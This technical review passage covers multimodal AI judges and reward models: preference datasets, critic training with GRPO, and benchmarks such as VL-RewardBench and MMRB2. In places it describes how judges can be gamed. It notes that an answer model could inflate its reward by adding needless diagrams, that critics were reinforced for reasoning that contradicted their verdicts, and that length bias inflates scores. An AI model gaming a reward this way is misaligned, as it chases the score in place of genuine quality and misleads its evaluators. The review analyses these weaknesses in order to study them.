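Zhang and colleagues took the opposite view, that current models are not sensitive enough to small differences between answers. More than 50 annotators spent two months scoring and ranking answers to MM-RLHF's 30,000 prompts and explaining their choices, which produced over 120,000 preference pairs. Long-answer questions took more than eight minutes each on average, so the 9,575 about images alone come to nearly 1,300 hours.

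In a test on 170 of the human-ranked pairs, GPT-4o chose the preferred answer 74% of the time and got every pair right for only half of the prompts. Its accuracy was 95% on long answers and 56% on short ones. The test used the annotators' own rankings as the correct answers, so it can't show how often a second group of people would have agreed with them.

Training LLaVA-OneVision-7B on MM-RLHF cut its average rate of unsafe behaviour from 40.2% to 13.9% and raised its win rate on WildVision, a test of conversation, from 15.2% to 37.2%. Gains on hallucination were small, and scores fell slightly on a test with high-resolution images. In an earlier comparison using 1,400 prompts from each dataset, Li, Xie and colleagues found that VLFeedback led to better general perception, but RLHF-V, in which people had corrected false statements, led to fewer hallucinations.

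### What the student inherits

A model trained on these labels also learns from the judge's mistakes. VLFeedback's audit found cases where GPT-4V misread the image or gave contradictory reasons. In the table above, when the acceptance rate of claim-by-claim labels fell from 96.7% to 90.0%, hallucinated descriptions rose from 20.6% to 33.0%. Label accuracy isn't the only factor, since VLFeedback's labels had a slightly higher acceptance rate than the 12B judge's but produced a worse model, possibly because VLFeedback's answers came from a mixture of other models.

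The evidence that student models inherit a preference for long answers is weaker. Li, Xie and colleagues warn that GPT-4V may favour verbose but inaccurate answers, and they found that Silkie's average answer on one hallucination test rose from 22.3 words to 27.3. But its score on that test also improved, and nobody reran the training with length held equal, so the judge's preference has not been shown to cause the longer answers. Nor do GPT-4V's high ratings of its own answers, which averaged 4.70 when no other model reached 4, establish that it is biased towards them. It was probably the best model in the pool, though it may also have favoured its own style.

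Zhang and colleagues' point about subtle differences implies a limit on what a student can learn from a judge's labels. If a judge can't tell whether a gauge reads 40 or 45, its labels on that question are random, and collecting more of them won't help. This limit doesn't rule out a student beating its judge overall, and several have done so on particular tests. After four rounds of training on fresh labels, Yu and colleagues' 7B model hallucinated objects in 10.5% of descriptions, compared with 12.6% for its 34B judge. Checking a claim is easier than writing a description without errors, so training on a judge's labels can make a student's descriptions more accurate than the judge's own. But on MMStar, a test of general ability, the student scored only 35.4 against the judge's 51.6.

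Information from outside the judge can also help a trained model surpass it. In *RationalRewards* (2026), the open Qwen3-VL-32B wrote explanations for preference pairs that already had labels, and an 8B critic trained on them beat its teacher on all five measures of agreement with preferences. A critic trained by ordinary distillation from the same teacher scored below the teacher on all five.

### Terms of use, retired judges and ageing labels

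Contracts limit how the output of proprietary judges can be used. OpenAI's terms of use have long barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic and Google have had similar restrictions. It is unclear whether a small academic VLM counts as competing with GPT-5, or how far the terms bind someone who downloads a published dataset. A company that plans to sell its model has more reason to worry than a university. An open judge avoids these providers' terms, but its own licence may contain a similar restriction. Meta's licence for Llama 2, for example, prohibited using its output to improve other language models.

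Recent datasets depend less on a single proprietary judge. *PosterReward*'s panel includes one open model, *RationalRewards* uses an open teacher throughout, and *Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing* (2026) returns to human annotation for about 10,000 pairs.

Providers can also withdraw a judge, as OpenAI did in December 2024 with gpt-4-vision-preview, the version used to label VLFeedback. The labels remain, but nobody can use the same judge to add more or recheck a suspicious one. Silent updates are harder to notice, because a provider can switch an undated model name to a new version halfway through a labelling run. The usual precaution is to request a dated version, as *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026) does with the 14 April 2025 release of GPT-4.1 for its evaluations. The provider can retire that version too, so it is worth saving the exact prompts and raw replies.

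Labels can become outdated even if the judge doesn't change. VLFeedback's pairs mostly record the mistakes of 2023 models, and a current model learns little from avoiding errors it no longer makes. *PosterReward* reports an example from image generation, in which HPSv3 chose the better poster 72.9% of the time when the images came from older generators such as Flux, but only 41.2% with newer ones such as Seedream 4.0. The newer posters were closer in quality, which would move accuracy towards 50% but not below it, so HPSv3 seems to have preferred features that people now count against a poster.

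Researchers still train models on old labels. *You Only Judge Once*, from April 2026, took about 137,000 of its 436,000 training examples from MM-RLHF, RLAIF-V and LLaVA-Critic, a 2024 dataset for training critics.

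## Training an open critic or reward model

Researchers can also use datasets such as VLFeedback to train a judge that anyone can download and run. Most open judges released since 2024 start from a VLM with about 7 billion parameters, and they differ mainly in what they output. Some return a single number, while others write out a judgment, as GPT-4V does. Since 2025, researchers have used reinforcement learning to train this second kind to reason before giving a verdict.

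### A single number

In *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained an open VLM with the Bradley–Terry loss. A small layer, the scalar head, computes the score from the average of the model's internal states over all question and answer tokens. The vision encoder stays frozen, so training can change how the model uses the image features but cannot add detail to them.

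In *Skywork-VL Reward*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a similar model on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and put most of their effort into the data. They cleaned about 200,000 pairs from public datasets and trained a first reward model on them. They used its scores to find pairs whose preferred answer scored low or barely beat the rejected one, and had GPT-4o rewrite the preferred answers in those pairs. After they added human comparisons on science and mathematics problems, the final set had about 190,000 pairs. On VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of 1,250 comparisons, the trained model chose the better answer 73.1% of the time, compared with 48.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B without this training. The rewriting makes the pairs clearer, but it could teach the model to favour GPT-4o's style.

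Reward models are known to learn to equate length with quality. To prevent this, Zang and colleagues removed pairs in which the preferred answer was much longer than the rejected one. When they left those pairs in and trained a chat model on the resulting rewards, its benchmark scores went up. They point out that GPT-4o grades some of these benchmarks and tends to overrate long answers, so the higher scores may not reflect better answers.

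### LLaVA-Critic and written judgments

A VLM can also learn to judge by imitating written judgments. The loss is the standard one for fine-tuning, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each next token of the example. *Prometheus-Vision* (2024) used this approach with 15,000 detailed grading criteria, but the resulting critic could not follow instructions to compare two answers. Later that year, *LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a critic that can both score and compare answers.

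The critic's training set has about 113,000 examples. For the roughly 73,000 pointwise examples, Xiong and colleagues took questions from eight public datasets, answers mostly from the 12 models in VLFeedback, and grading instructions from seven benchmarks that use a GPT model as judge. GPT-4o then scored each answer and justified the score. The other 40,000 examples are pairwise: 20,000 VLFeedback pairs with a clear gap in GPT-4V's ratings, 5,000 VLFeedback ties, and about 15,000 pairs from two datasets with human feedback. GPT-4o received each pair's preference label and wrote a reason to fit it, so the critic learned from pairwise explanations that may not reflect how anyone reached the verdict.

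Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B and 72B versions of LLaVA-OneVision for one epoch on this data. The correlation between the 7B model's scores and GPT-4o's rose from 0.36 to 0.73 on seven benchmarks. The training set had included these benchmarks' grading instructions, but with different questions. Before training, the 7B model often gave almost every answer the same score, such as 6 on one benchmark.

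Agreement with people improved less. On 2,000 comparisons from WildVision Arena, where users vote on answers about images, the 7B critic's accuracy rose from 64.0% to 72.2% with ties excluded, close to GPT-4o's 73.4%. On the benchmark from *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, whose instructions were new to the critic, its scores had a correlation of only 0.31 with human scores, compared with 0.39 for the 72B critic and 0.44 for GPT-4o. A critic that copies GPT-4o's scores evidently matches human judgment only partly, particularly as GPT-4o itself agrees with people only moderately.

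The more important test was whether the critic could improve another model. LLaVA-OneVision-7B generated five answers to each question, and LLaVA-Critic compared each pair in both orders, for 20 comparisons per question. Xiong and colleagues added up the margins by which each answer beat or lost to the others, then used the best and worst answers as a preference pair for DPO. They repeated the cycle three times, with new answers from the updated model each time. They also ran it with two other judges, LLaVA-OneVision-7B without critic training and a reward model from the LLaVA-RLHF project trained on human preferences.

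| Source of the preferences | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | WildVision-Bench | LiveBench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 90.7 | 54.0 | 77.1 | 3.19 |
| Untrained LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 98.6 | 66.6 | 84.0 | 3.79 |
| LLaVA-RLHF reward model | 97.5 | 64.1 | 83.1 | 4.01 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 100.3 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 3.91 |

LLaVA-Critic did best on the three conversation tests, and the reward model trained on human preferences did best on MMHal-Bench, which measures hallucination. But the untrained judge produced most of the gain (12.6 of the 13.3 points on WildVision-Bench, for example). GPT models grade most of these tests, and LLaVA-Critic had learned to imitate GPT-4o under three of the four sets of grading instructions, so its small lead may partly reflect similarity to the graders.

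The critic also improved results without further training of the answer model. Using it to choose the best of five answers raised the trained model's score on LLaVA-Wilder, a harder conversation test, from 71.6 to 74.8. Running the judge locally also saved money. Xiong and colleagues estimate that using GPT-4o for the three rounds of DPO would have cost about $690.

Overall judgments work better as a reward for some purposes than for others. With the older LLaVA-1.5-7B as the answer model, RLAIF-V's claim-by-claim checking raised the MMHal-Bench score from 1.94 to 3.04, while LLaVA-Critic's overall judgments raised it only to 2.07. But on WildVision-Bench, LLaVA-Critic raised the score from 20.4 to 29.2, while RLAIF-V lowered it slightly. RLAIF-V also lowered the score on MME's perception test by about 150 points, compared with about 10 for LLaVA-Critic.

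### Rewarding a correct verdict

Reinforcement learning needs no example explanations. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, took LLaVA-Critic's 40,000 pairwise examples and threw away everything GPT-4o had written about them. The critic receives an image, a question and two answers, writes its own reasoning, and then names the better answer or declares a tie. Its reward is:

reward = 0.9 × (1 if the verdict matches the label) + 0.1 × (1 if the output follows the format)

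Suppose the critic judges the same pair eight times, always follows the format, and matches the label six times. The six matching outputs earn 1.0 and the other two earn 0.1. GRPO converts these rewards to advantages of about +0.58 and −1.73, which makes the reasoning that led to the labelled verdict more likely. A verdict counts as correct if it agrees with the dataset. GPT-4V labelled 25,000 of the 40,000 pairs, so the critic can still learn its mistakes even though it never sees GPT-4V's prose.

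GRPO gets no training signal from pairs that the critic always judges correctly, so *R1-Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning only on difficult pairs. GPT-4o tried to judge each of 200,000 pairs up to three times, and a pair counted as difficult if GPT-4o misjudged it at least once. The critic was first trained on GPT-4o's written comparisons, then on the difficult pairs with reinforcement learning.

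*Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes UnifiedReward-Think, a critic that instead learns from its own failures. The model first learns a reasoning format from 5,000 GPT-4o examples about generated images. It then judges a large mixed dataset, and Wang and colleagues fine-tune it on the outputs that reached the right verdict. They use GRPO to train it on the pairs it got wrong.

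Rewarding only the verdict has a weakness: with two answers to choose from, bad reasoning leads to the right one about half the time. During training, Zhang and colleagues saw critics argue that answer 2 was better and then choose answer 1. When answer 1 matched the label, the reward reinforced the contradiction. They added a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to check whether the verdict followed from the reasoning:

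reward = correct × (1 + 0.5 × consistent) + 0.5 × format

A correctly formatted output earns 2.0 if its verdict is correct and consistent with its reasoning, 1.5 if the verdict is correct but contradicts the reasoning, and 0.5 if the verdict is wrong. The critic therefore earns no extra reward for arguing coherently for a wrong answer. UnifiedReward-Think addresses contradictions through its output format, in which the critic scores each candidate on several qualities and adds up the scores to reach a verdict. Neither method checks whether the critic's reasons are true of the image.

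Zhang and colleagues also found that training could collapse once the critic was usually right. They standardised rewards across each batch, so if 255 of 256 outputs earn 1 and the other earns 0, the output that earns 0 gets an advantage of about −16. One mislabelled pair could therefore dominate an update. To prevent this, they ignored any advantage more than three standard deviations from the mean and limited extreme changes in probability before computing the loss. Removing the advantage filter lowered accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 71.9% to 69.0%.

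LLaVA-Critic-R1 also got better at answering questions, although it was trained directly only on judging answers. Its score rose from 50.6 to 55.2 on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, and from 67.8 to 74.0 on MathVista, a mathematics test. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to the habit of reasoning before answering and to better perception, since comparing two answers requires checking both against the image. When the model also picked the best of 128 of its own answers in a knockout tournament, its MMMU score reached 66.4, compared with 60.0 for taking the most common answer. A perfect judge would have reached 95.9, but that gap overstates the critic's failings because most MMMU questions are multiple choice, and 128 attempts will often include the right letter by luck.

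### Whether written reasoning makes a critic more accurate

Zhang and colleagues compared four kinds of judge trained on the same 200,000 pairs and the same base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On VL-RewardBench, a scalar head reached 56.4%, and a hybrid that wrote a critique before scoring reached 60.8%. A critic fine-tuned on GPT-4o's written comparisons reached 64.8%, and reinforcement learning raised this to 71.9%. Accuracy rose most on hallucination, from 56.0% with the scalar head to 85.7%.

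This evidence for reasoning is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, the scalar head and the hybrid scored each answer alone, while the other two critics saw both answers together. Zhang and colleagues think this difference explains much of the fine-tuned critic's lead. Second, Skywork-VL Reward reached 73.1% with a scalar head on the same base model and a similar number of pairs. The 56.4% therefore reflects that dataset and training run more than scalar heads in general.

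The LLaVA-Critic-R1 experiments separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of rewarding correct verdicts. Telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to think first raised its VL-RewardBench score from 50.7% to 52.1%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format raised it to 55.6%, and adding the reward for correct verdicts raised it to 61.5%. Fine-tuning on LLaVA-Critic's full set of written judgments reached 52.5%. On a second benchmark, from MM-RLHF, thinking first made no difference and the format reward lowered accuracy by two points. General reasoning skill didn't carry over to judging. ThinkLite-VL-7B, a version of the same model trained to solve visual problems, scored 47.3% on VL-RewardBench.

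In UnifiedReward-Think, reasoning seems to matter more during training than during judging. The starting model scored 67.5% on VL-RewardBench. Learning to write GPT-4o-style reasoning lowered this to 66.9%, fine-tuning on its own correct outputs raised it to 72.1%, and GRPO raised it to 73.8%. The finished critic still scored 73.1% when it gave verdicts without reasoning. GRPO without reasoning at any stage reached only 69.0%, but that version also skipped the two rounds of fine-tuning, so the comparison isn't quite fair. The benefit was small for generated images, where scores were 72.5% with written reasoning, 71.9% without it, and 70.9% before training.

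*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a result in the opposite direction. On its benchmark, a reward model with a scalar head scored 65.4%, while a critic trained by reinforcement learning to reason scored 60.2%. But the two had different base models, and the scalar model was trained on 317,000 pairs while the critic was trained on 10,000. The scalar model also had an advantage that the critic didn't. The benchmark includes ties, and for scalar models Jin and colleagues counted a pair as tied when the scores differed by less than a threshold, which they chose to maximise accuracy on the benchmark itself.

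Reasoning critics can also gain accuracy by voting. Taking the majority of 15 sampled verdicts raised R1-Reward's score on VL-RewardBench from 71.9% to 76.5%. Zhang and colleagues also report that at least one of the 15 was correct for nearly every pair, which they see as a sign of untapped ability. However, 15 random guesses between two verdicts would include the correct one more than 99.99% of the time.

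### One judge for several tasks

Training a separate judge for each task is expensive, and what a model learns from one task may help with another. UnifiedReward, the starting point for UnifiedReward-Think, judges answers to questions about images and videos, as well as generated images and videos. It is a fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision-7B and can give a verdict with or without a short reason. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025) uses the model's verdicts to build DPO datasets of 10,000 to 14,000 pairs for models that answer such questions and for image and video generators.

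Omni-Reward also covers audio and 3D objects. Its benchmark has 3,725 human-labelled pairs across nine tasks. Each pair comes with a written criterion, and changing it can reverse the preference. For example, which of two answers about quantum physics is better depends on whether the reader wants equations or is a beginner. Jin and colleagues found that training on only one kind of task could lower accuracy on others. After training only on answers about images, the scalar model's accuracy on generated images fell from 47.4% to 41.5%. After training only on generated images and videos, its accuracy on answers about images fell from 51.9% to 45.8%. Training on all the data improved both, to 58.4% and 60.2%.

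The mixed training also raised accuracy on generated audio from 21.9% to 64.0%, although the training data contained no audio. Some of this gain probably does not come from transfer of judgment, because 21.9% is below what guessing among three options would give, and text-only training had already raised accuracy to 56.0%. Without the 69,000 training pairs that included written criteria, overall accuracy was 58.7% instead of 65.4%.

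The clearest test of generalisation is *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Wu, Kan and colleagues at Meta (2026). They trained Qwen3-VL-30B on six datasets covering image-text match, visual quality and safety. Every training question concerned a single image. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with GRPO, which used a reward for correct verdicts and format much like LLaVA-Critic-R1's. They measured macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives both answers equal weight.

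The methods scored about the same on the six training tasks. The average score was 79.7 for the multi-task critic trained with GRPO, 79.9 for one fine-tuned on all six tasks, and 79.9 for six separate GRPO critics. Fine-tuning was clearly better on UnsafeBench, the safety dataset, with 89.5 against 85.2. Wu and colleagues suspect that fine-tuned models memorise patterns that the training and test images share.

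The difference appeared on MJ-Bench, which uses a comparison format missing from the training data. The model is given two images and must choose which one is safer or matches the prompt better.

| Judge | Prompt match | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B, untrained | 59.4 | 73.1 |
| Fine-tuned on all six tasks | 55.8 | 49.4 |
| GRPO on all six tasks | 60.6 | 82.2 |

Fine-tuning made the judge worse, while GRPO raised its safety score by nine points and its prompt-match score by only about one. The GRPO critic writes out its reasoning and the fine-tuned one learned to answer directly, so it is unclear from this experiment whether the reasoning or the reinforcement learning prevented the same decline under GRPO.

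### What speaks for each design

The published VL-RewardBench scores of Skywork-VL Reward, R1-Reward and UnifiedReward-Think are too close to rank the three models or their designs. The benchmark has 1,250 comparisons, so each score has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way.

| Judge | Year | Output | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic, 8B | 2024 | Written judgment | 41.2% |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 2025 | Score | 65.8% |
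| UnifiedReward | 2025 | Verdict or short judgment | 67.5% |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 2025 | Score | 73.1% |
| R1-Reward | 2025 | Reasoning, then verdict | 71.9% |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 2025 | Reasoning, then verdict | 73.8% |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 2025 | Reasoning, then verdict | 61.5% |
| Omni-Reward, scalar version | 2026 | Score | 76.3% |

The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 65.8%. Omni-Reward's lead comes almost entirely from hallucination, where it scored 89.3%. On general questions it scored 50.8%, compared with 84.7% for IXC-2.5-Reward, so the best reward model depends on what the answer model needs to learn.

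Scalar heads are clearly faster because they generate no text. UnifiedReward takes about one second to give a bare verdict and three to give one with a short reason. At those rates, one copy of the judge would need 48 hours to score the 172,800 images in the Arena training run with bare verdicts and 144 hours with short reasons. Long reasoning would take more time. As a compromise, UnifiedReward-Think suggests training the critic with reasoning and then using it without.

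A scalar head also gives finely graded scores, so there are fewer ties in GRPO. But these scores are not calibrated. Wang and colleagues say that Skywork-VL Reward has this problem, and Zang and colleagues found that their model's average score differed between subjects such as documents and mathematics. LLaVA-Critic can write a score on a stated scale, but only in coarse steps, and R1-Reward gives no score.

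Written reasons help people find a judge's mistakes. If a judge writes that an answer lost because it miscounted train carriages, a developer can count them in the picture. The reason may still be a rationalisation, as R1-Reward's contradictions showed, so it is useful for deciding what to check but weaker evidence of why the judge decided as it did.

There is less evidence on which judges will work best as generators improve. When comparing pairs of newer posters, HPSv3 picked the worse one more often than the better one. It outputs only a score, and its users can only retrain it. Users of a critic that accepts written criteria can also change the instructions, though Omni-Reward gives a scalar model the same flexibility. Meta's results favour reinforcement learning over fine-tuning when the question format changes, but judging images from better generators is a different problem. If a frozen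 vision encoder misses a subtle flaw, a judge built on it will miss the flaw under any of these designs.

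## Checking a judge against human ratings

To check a judge, researchers have people rate a set of outputs, run the judge on the same outputs and measure how well the two agree. The result also depends on which outputs they choose and how they measure agreement. For example, a good judge tested on hard pairs of outputs and a mediocre judge tested on easy pairs could both have an accuracy of 74%.

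### Accuracy, correlation and chance

For pairs of outputs, the usual measure is accuracy, the share of pairs on which the judge and people pick the same output. Random guessing would score 50%. Allowing ties makes the task harder because there are then three possible verdicts. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen et al.) reports that GPT-4V's accuracy was 77% without ties and 64% with them.

For scores, researchers usually report a correlation. Pearson's correlation is 1 when the judge's scores rise in a straight line with people's and 0 when there is no linear relationship. It ignores constant offsets, so a judge that rates every answer one point too high still gets a 1. *Judge Anything* (Pu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on generated images, video and audio. Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores had a correlation of 0.42 with people's, compared with 0.33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. But Flash's scores differed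 from people's by an average of 1.54 points on the five-point scale, compared with 1.27 for Pro.

A constant offset in a judge's scores does no harm in GRPO, which subtracts the group mean. But a correlation with human ratings calculated across many prompts can mislead. A judge that gives low scores to every output for difficult prompts will correlate with human ratings, even if it can't tell apart two outputs for the same prompt.

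Raw agreement also looks too good when one verdict is much more common than the other. If 95 of 100 images are correct, a judge that passes every image agrees with people 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their own proportions of verdicts but assigned them at random. For the judge that passes everything, it is 95%, so kappa is 0. With balanced pairs, chance agreement is 50%, so an accuracy of 75% corresponds to a kappa of 0.5. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026), people marked generated images as correct or wrong. Two raters agreed on 98 of 100 images, for a kappa of 0.95. On another 100 images, two raters agreed on 93, for a kappa of 0.84.

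Each of these figures should be compared with the same figure for human raters, because people disagree too. If two people pick the same image 75% of the time, a judge that agrees with one of them 74% of the time does about as well as another person would. Both figures must use the same reference, such as a single rater or a majority vote. Suppose each rater independently picks the better output 85% of the time. Two raters then agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of pairs, but the majority of three raters picks the better output 93.9% of the time. A perfect judge would therefore match the majority on 93.9% of pairs, and a judge that matched it on only 74.5% would be much worse than perfect.

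### How many pairs a test needs

A measured accuracy p on n independent pairs has a 95% margin of error of:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a judge's accuracy against human ratings is 75% on 200 pairs, the 95% margin of error is 6.0 points, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as 69% or as high as 81%. On 1,000 pairs the margin is 2.7 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs.

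The formula assumes the judge's mistakes are independent. Four answers to one question make six pairs, but a judge that misreads the photograph may get several of them wrong at once. Similarly, judging 1,000 pairs in both orders produces 2,000 verdicts, but the resulting estimate is less precise than one from 2,000 separate pairs.

Testing two judges on the same pairs makes the comparison a little more precise, because pairs that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in their scores. If exactly one of the two is right on 20% of 1,000 pairs, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.96 × √(0.2 / 1,000), or 2.8 points, compared with 3.8 points if the scores are treated as independent.

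### The earlier benchmarks

Chen and colleagues collected 4,414 images with instructions from 14 datasets, including photographs, charts and web pages. Six of the researchers rated the answers themselves, so the raters were careful but a narrow group. With ties excluded, GPT-4V's accuracy against the human ratings ranged from 65% on science questions to 92% on a dataset built from generated images. Gemini mostly gave scores around 4 out of 5 and seldom gave a 1 or a 2.

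VL-RewardBench followed later in 2024. It has 1,247 pairs of answers about images, which *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* breaks down into 749 on hallucination, 317 on reasoning and 181 on general questions. Overall accuracy therefore depends mostly on the hallucination pairs. According to *Learning What Matters* (2026), Skywork-VL Reward beats IXC-2.5-Reward by 73.0% to 66.2% overall, but by only 68.8% to 68.6% when the three categories count equally. GPT-4o-mini chose the right answer on only 34.5% of the hallucination pairs.

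VL-RewardBench also overlaps with the RLAIF-V training set, which some critics learn from. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* reports 326 overlapping pairs and gives models trained on RLAIF-V a second score on only the other 921. *Rationale Matters* (2026) reports a reward model that scores 93.1% on hallucination and 75.2% overall, so most of the room for improvement is in the two smaller categories.

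The first Multimodal RewardBench (2025) has 5,211 pairs with expert labels. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), they cover correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and visual question answering. The public release has only 4,711 of the pairs because it leaves out those on toxicity, so outsiders can't directly compare their overall scores with the published ones. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) summarises both benchmarks as showing that even the strongest judges do poorly when a task needs sustained visual reasoning.

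Both of those benchmarks cover only written answers. *Judge Anything* added generated images, video and audio, with 1,500 prompts across 15 combinations of input and output. Judges did worse on generated media. Given a checklist for each prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people on 84% of pairs for understanding tasks, ties excluded, and 70% for generation tasks. On understanding tasks, the checklists raised the correlation between its scores and human ratings from 0.46 to 0.75, and GPT-4o's from 0.46 to 0.62. Gemini 1.5 Pro may have had an advantage because it drafted the checklists, which people then edited.

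### Multimodal RewardBench 2

Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2), from Hu and colleagues at Meta, tests judges of generated images. It has 1,000 pairs of outputs for each of four tasks: text-to-image generation, image editing, interleaved generation (a story or how-to guide that mixes text and pictures) and visual reasoning. The prompts come from 21 sources and the outputs from 23 models and agents, including GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

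For the first three tasks, Hu and colleagues began by removing pairs that were too easy. Nine judges, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5, compared each pair in both orders, and Hu and colleagues removed any pair on which at least 90% of the 18 verdicts agreed (in practice, at least 17). Three professional annotators then rated each of the roughly 5,900 remaining pairs on a seven-point scale, without knowing which model had made which output. Hu and colleagues dropped pairs whose ratings were more than four points apart, whose average was close to the middle of the scale, or whose majority vote was a tie. About half the pairs remained, and on these the annotators agreed with each other 95.6% of the time, excluding ties.

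Reasoning questions have known answers, so those pairs needed a different procedure. In each pair, the preferred response has the right answer, and all three annotators agreed that its reasoning had no major errors. The rejected response has either a wrong answer or a right answer with badly flawed reasoning.

| Judge | Text-to-image | Editing | Interleaved | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 |
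| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.4 | 57.1 | 48.4 | 47.5 |

GPT-4o, which many older benchmarks use as their grader, was barely better than guessing on reasoning. The specialised scorers did poorly on text-to-image pairs. CLIPScore scored 51.0%, ImageReward 54.0%, PickScore 58.6% and HPSv3 60.2%. Preference training did help HPSv3, whose base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 50.4%. Hu and colleagues suspect that these scorers learned from older generators' images and lose accuracy on newer ones.

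Other results also fit that explanation. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on MMRB2 and on GenAI-Bench, an older collection of about 1,700 comparisons from 2024. PickScore beat GPT-5.4 on GenAI-Bench, 70.0% to 64.2%, but lost to it on MMRB2, 57.6% to 67.5%.

A judge can also agree with human preferences without reading the image correctly. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, compared HPSv3 with the VLM it started from. Preference training had raised accuracy at predicting human choices from 56.6% to 66.8%, but accuracy on tests of matching an image to one of two descriptions fell from 89.4% to 76.5%. The images in a preference pair often differ in style and finish as well as content, so a model can learn to predict which one people prefer without checking the content.

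### Two outputs from one model

In 57.4% of MMRB2's pairs, both outputs come from the same model. Judges do worse on these same-model pairs. On text-to-image generation, the results were:

| Judge | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.4 | 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5 | 66.8 | 75.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.6 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.1 | 71.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro's gap of 9.3 points exceeds the margin of error, which is about 5 points with roughly 570 same-model and 430 different-model pairs. The same pattern appears for the top five judges in editing and interleaved generation. In reasoning, the gap nearly disappears, and Gemini 2.5 Pro does better on same-model pairs.

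Pairs of pictures from different models are easier to judge, partly because the models differ in overall quality. People preferred GPT-Image-1's pictures in 60% of its comparisons and FLUX's in only 37%, so a judge can get a fair number of pairs right by recognising the better model's polish. Two pictures from FLUX are similarly polished, so the judge has to find specific errors, such as a wrong colour or an extra finger.

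GRPO, rejection sampling and best-of-N selection all compare outputs from the same model, so the relevant accuracy on images is closer to 70% than 74% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 59% rather than 64% for Qwen3-VL-32B. Even these figures may not hold throughout a training run, because the generator changes and its outputs may become more alike.

### A preference for pictures

Responses to the reasoning questions can include pictures as well as text, such as a sketch drawn over the original image. When one response had pictures and the other was only text, every judge leaned towards the one with pictures. GPT-5 agreed with people on 88.2% of pairs where they preferred the response with pictures, but on only 38.9% where they preferred the text. Gemini 3 Pro had the smallest gap between these two rates of the leading judges, at 17.9 points. Gemma 3 27B agreed with people on only about one in ten pairs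 where they preferred the text.

The bias appeared both when the rejected response had a wrong answer and when only its reasoning was flawed. An answer model trained with such a judge could raise its reward by adding a diagram to every response, whether or not it helped.

### Why repeated votes hardly help

Asking a judge the same question several times and taking the majority verdict reduces random mistakes. If each verdict on a pair had an independent 70% chance of being right, the majority of nine would be right 90% of the time. Hu and colleagues took the majority of nine verdicts on 300 examples from each task. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and the two Gemini 2.5 models gained only 0.8 to 1.2 points (Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 71.3% to 72.5%), and the Qwen3-VL models did not improve.

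Taking nine votes instead of one requires nine times as many judge calls and adds only about a point of accuracy, because most of these judges' mistakes are consistent. A judge that misses an extra finger once will usually miss it in all nine votes. R1-Reward gained 4.6 points on VL-RewardBench from 15 votes, so voting can help more when a judge's verdicts vary.

### What filtering does to the percentages

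Removing easy pairs lowers every competent judge's score, and removing ambiguous pairs raises it. To see the size of each effect, suppose a judge is right on 98% of easy pairs, 74% of clear but difficult ones and 55% of ambiguous ones. If the original collection is 30% easy, 40% difficult and 30% ambiguous, its accuracy is:

0.3 × 98% + 0.4 × 74% + 0.3 × 55% = 75.5%

The filtered score of 74% is close to this only because the two effects happen to cancel. If 60% of the pairs were easy and 10% ambiguous, the same judge would score 86.5% before filtering.

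Kan and colleagues measured the second effect on GenAI-Bench. After removing ties, they had three experts label the pairs again and kept only the pairs where all three agreed with the original label. With the judges unchanged, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 74.2% for GPT-5.4, from 68.8% to 78.1% for HPSv2 and from 74.1% to 84.5% for their own judge, RubricRM.

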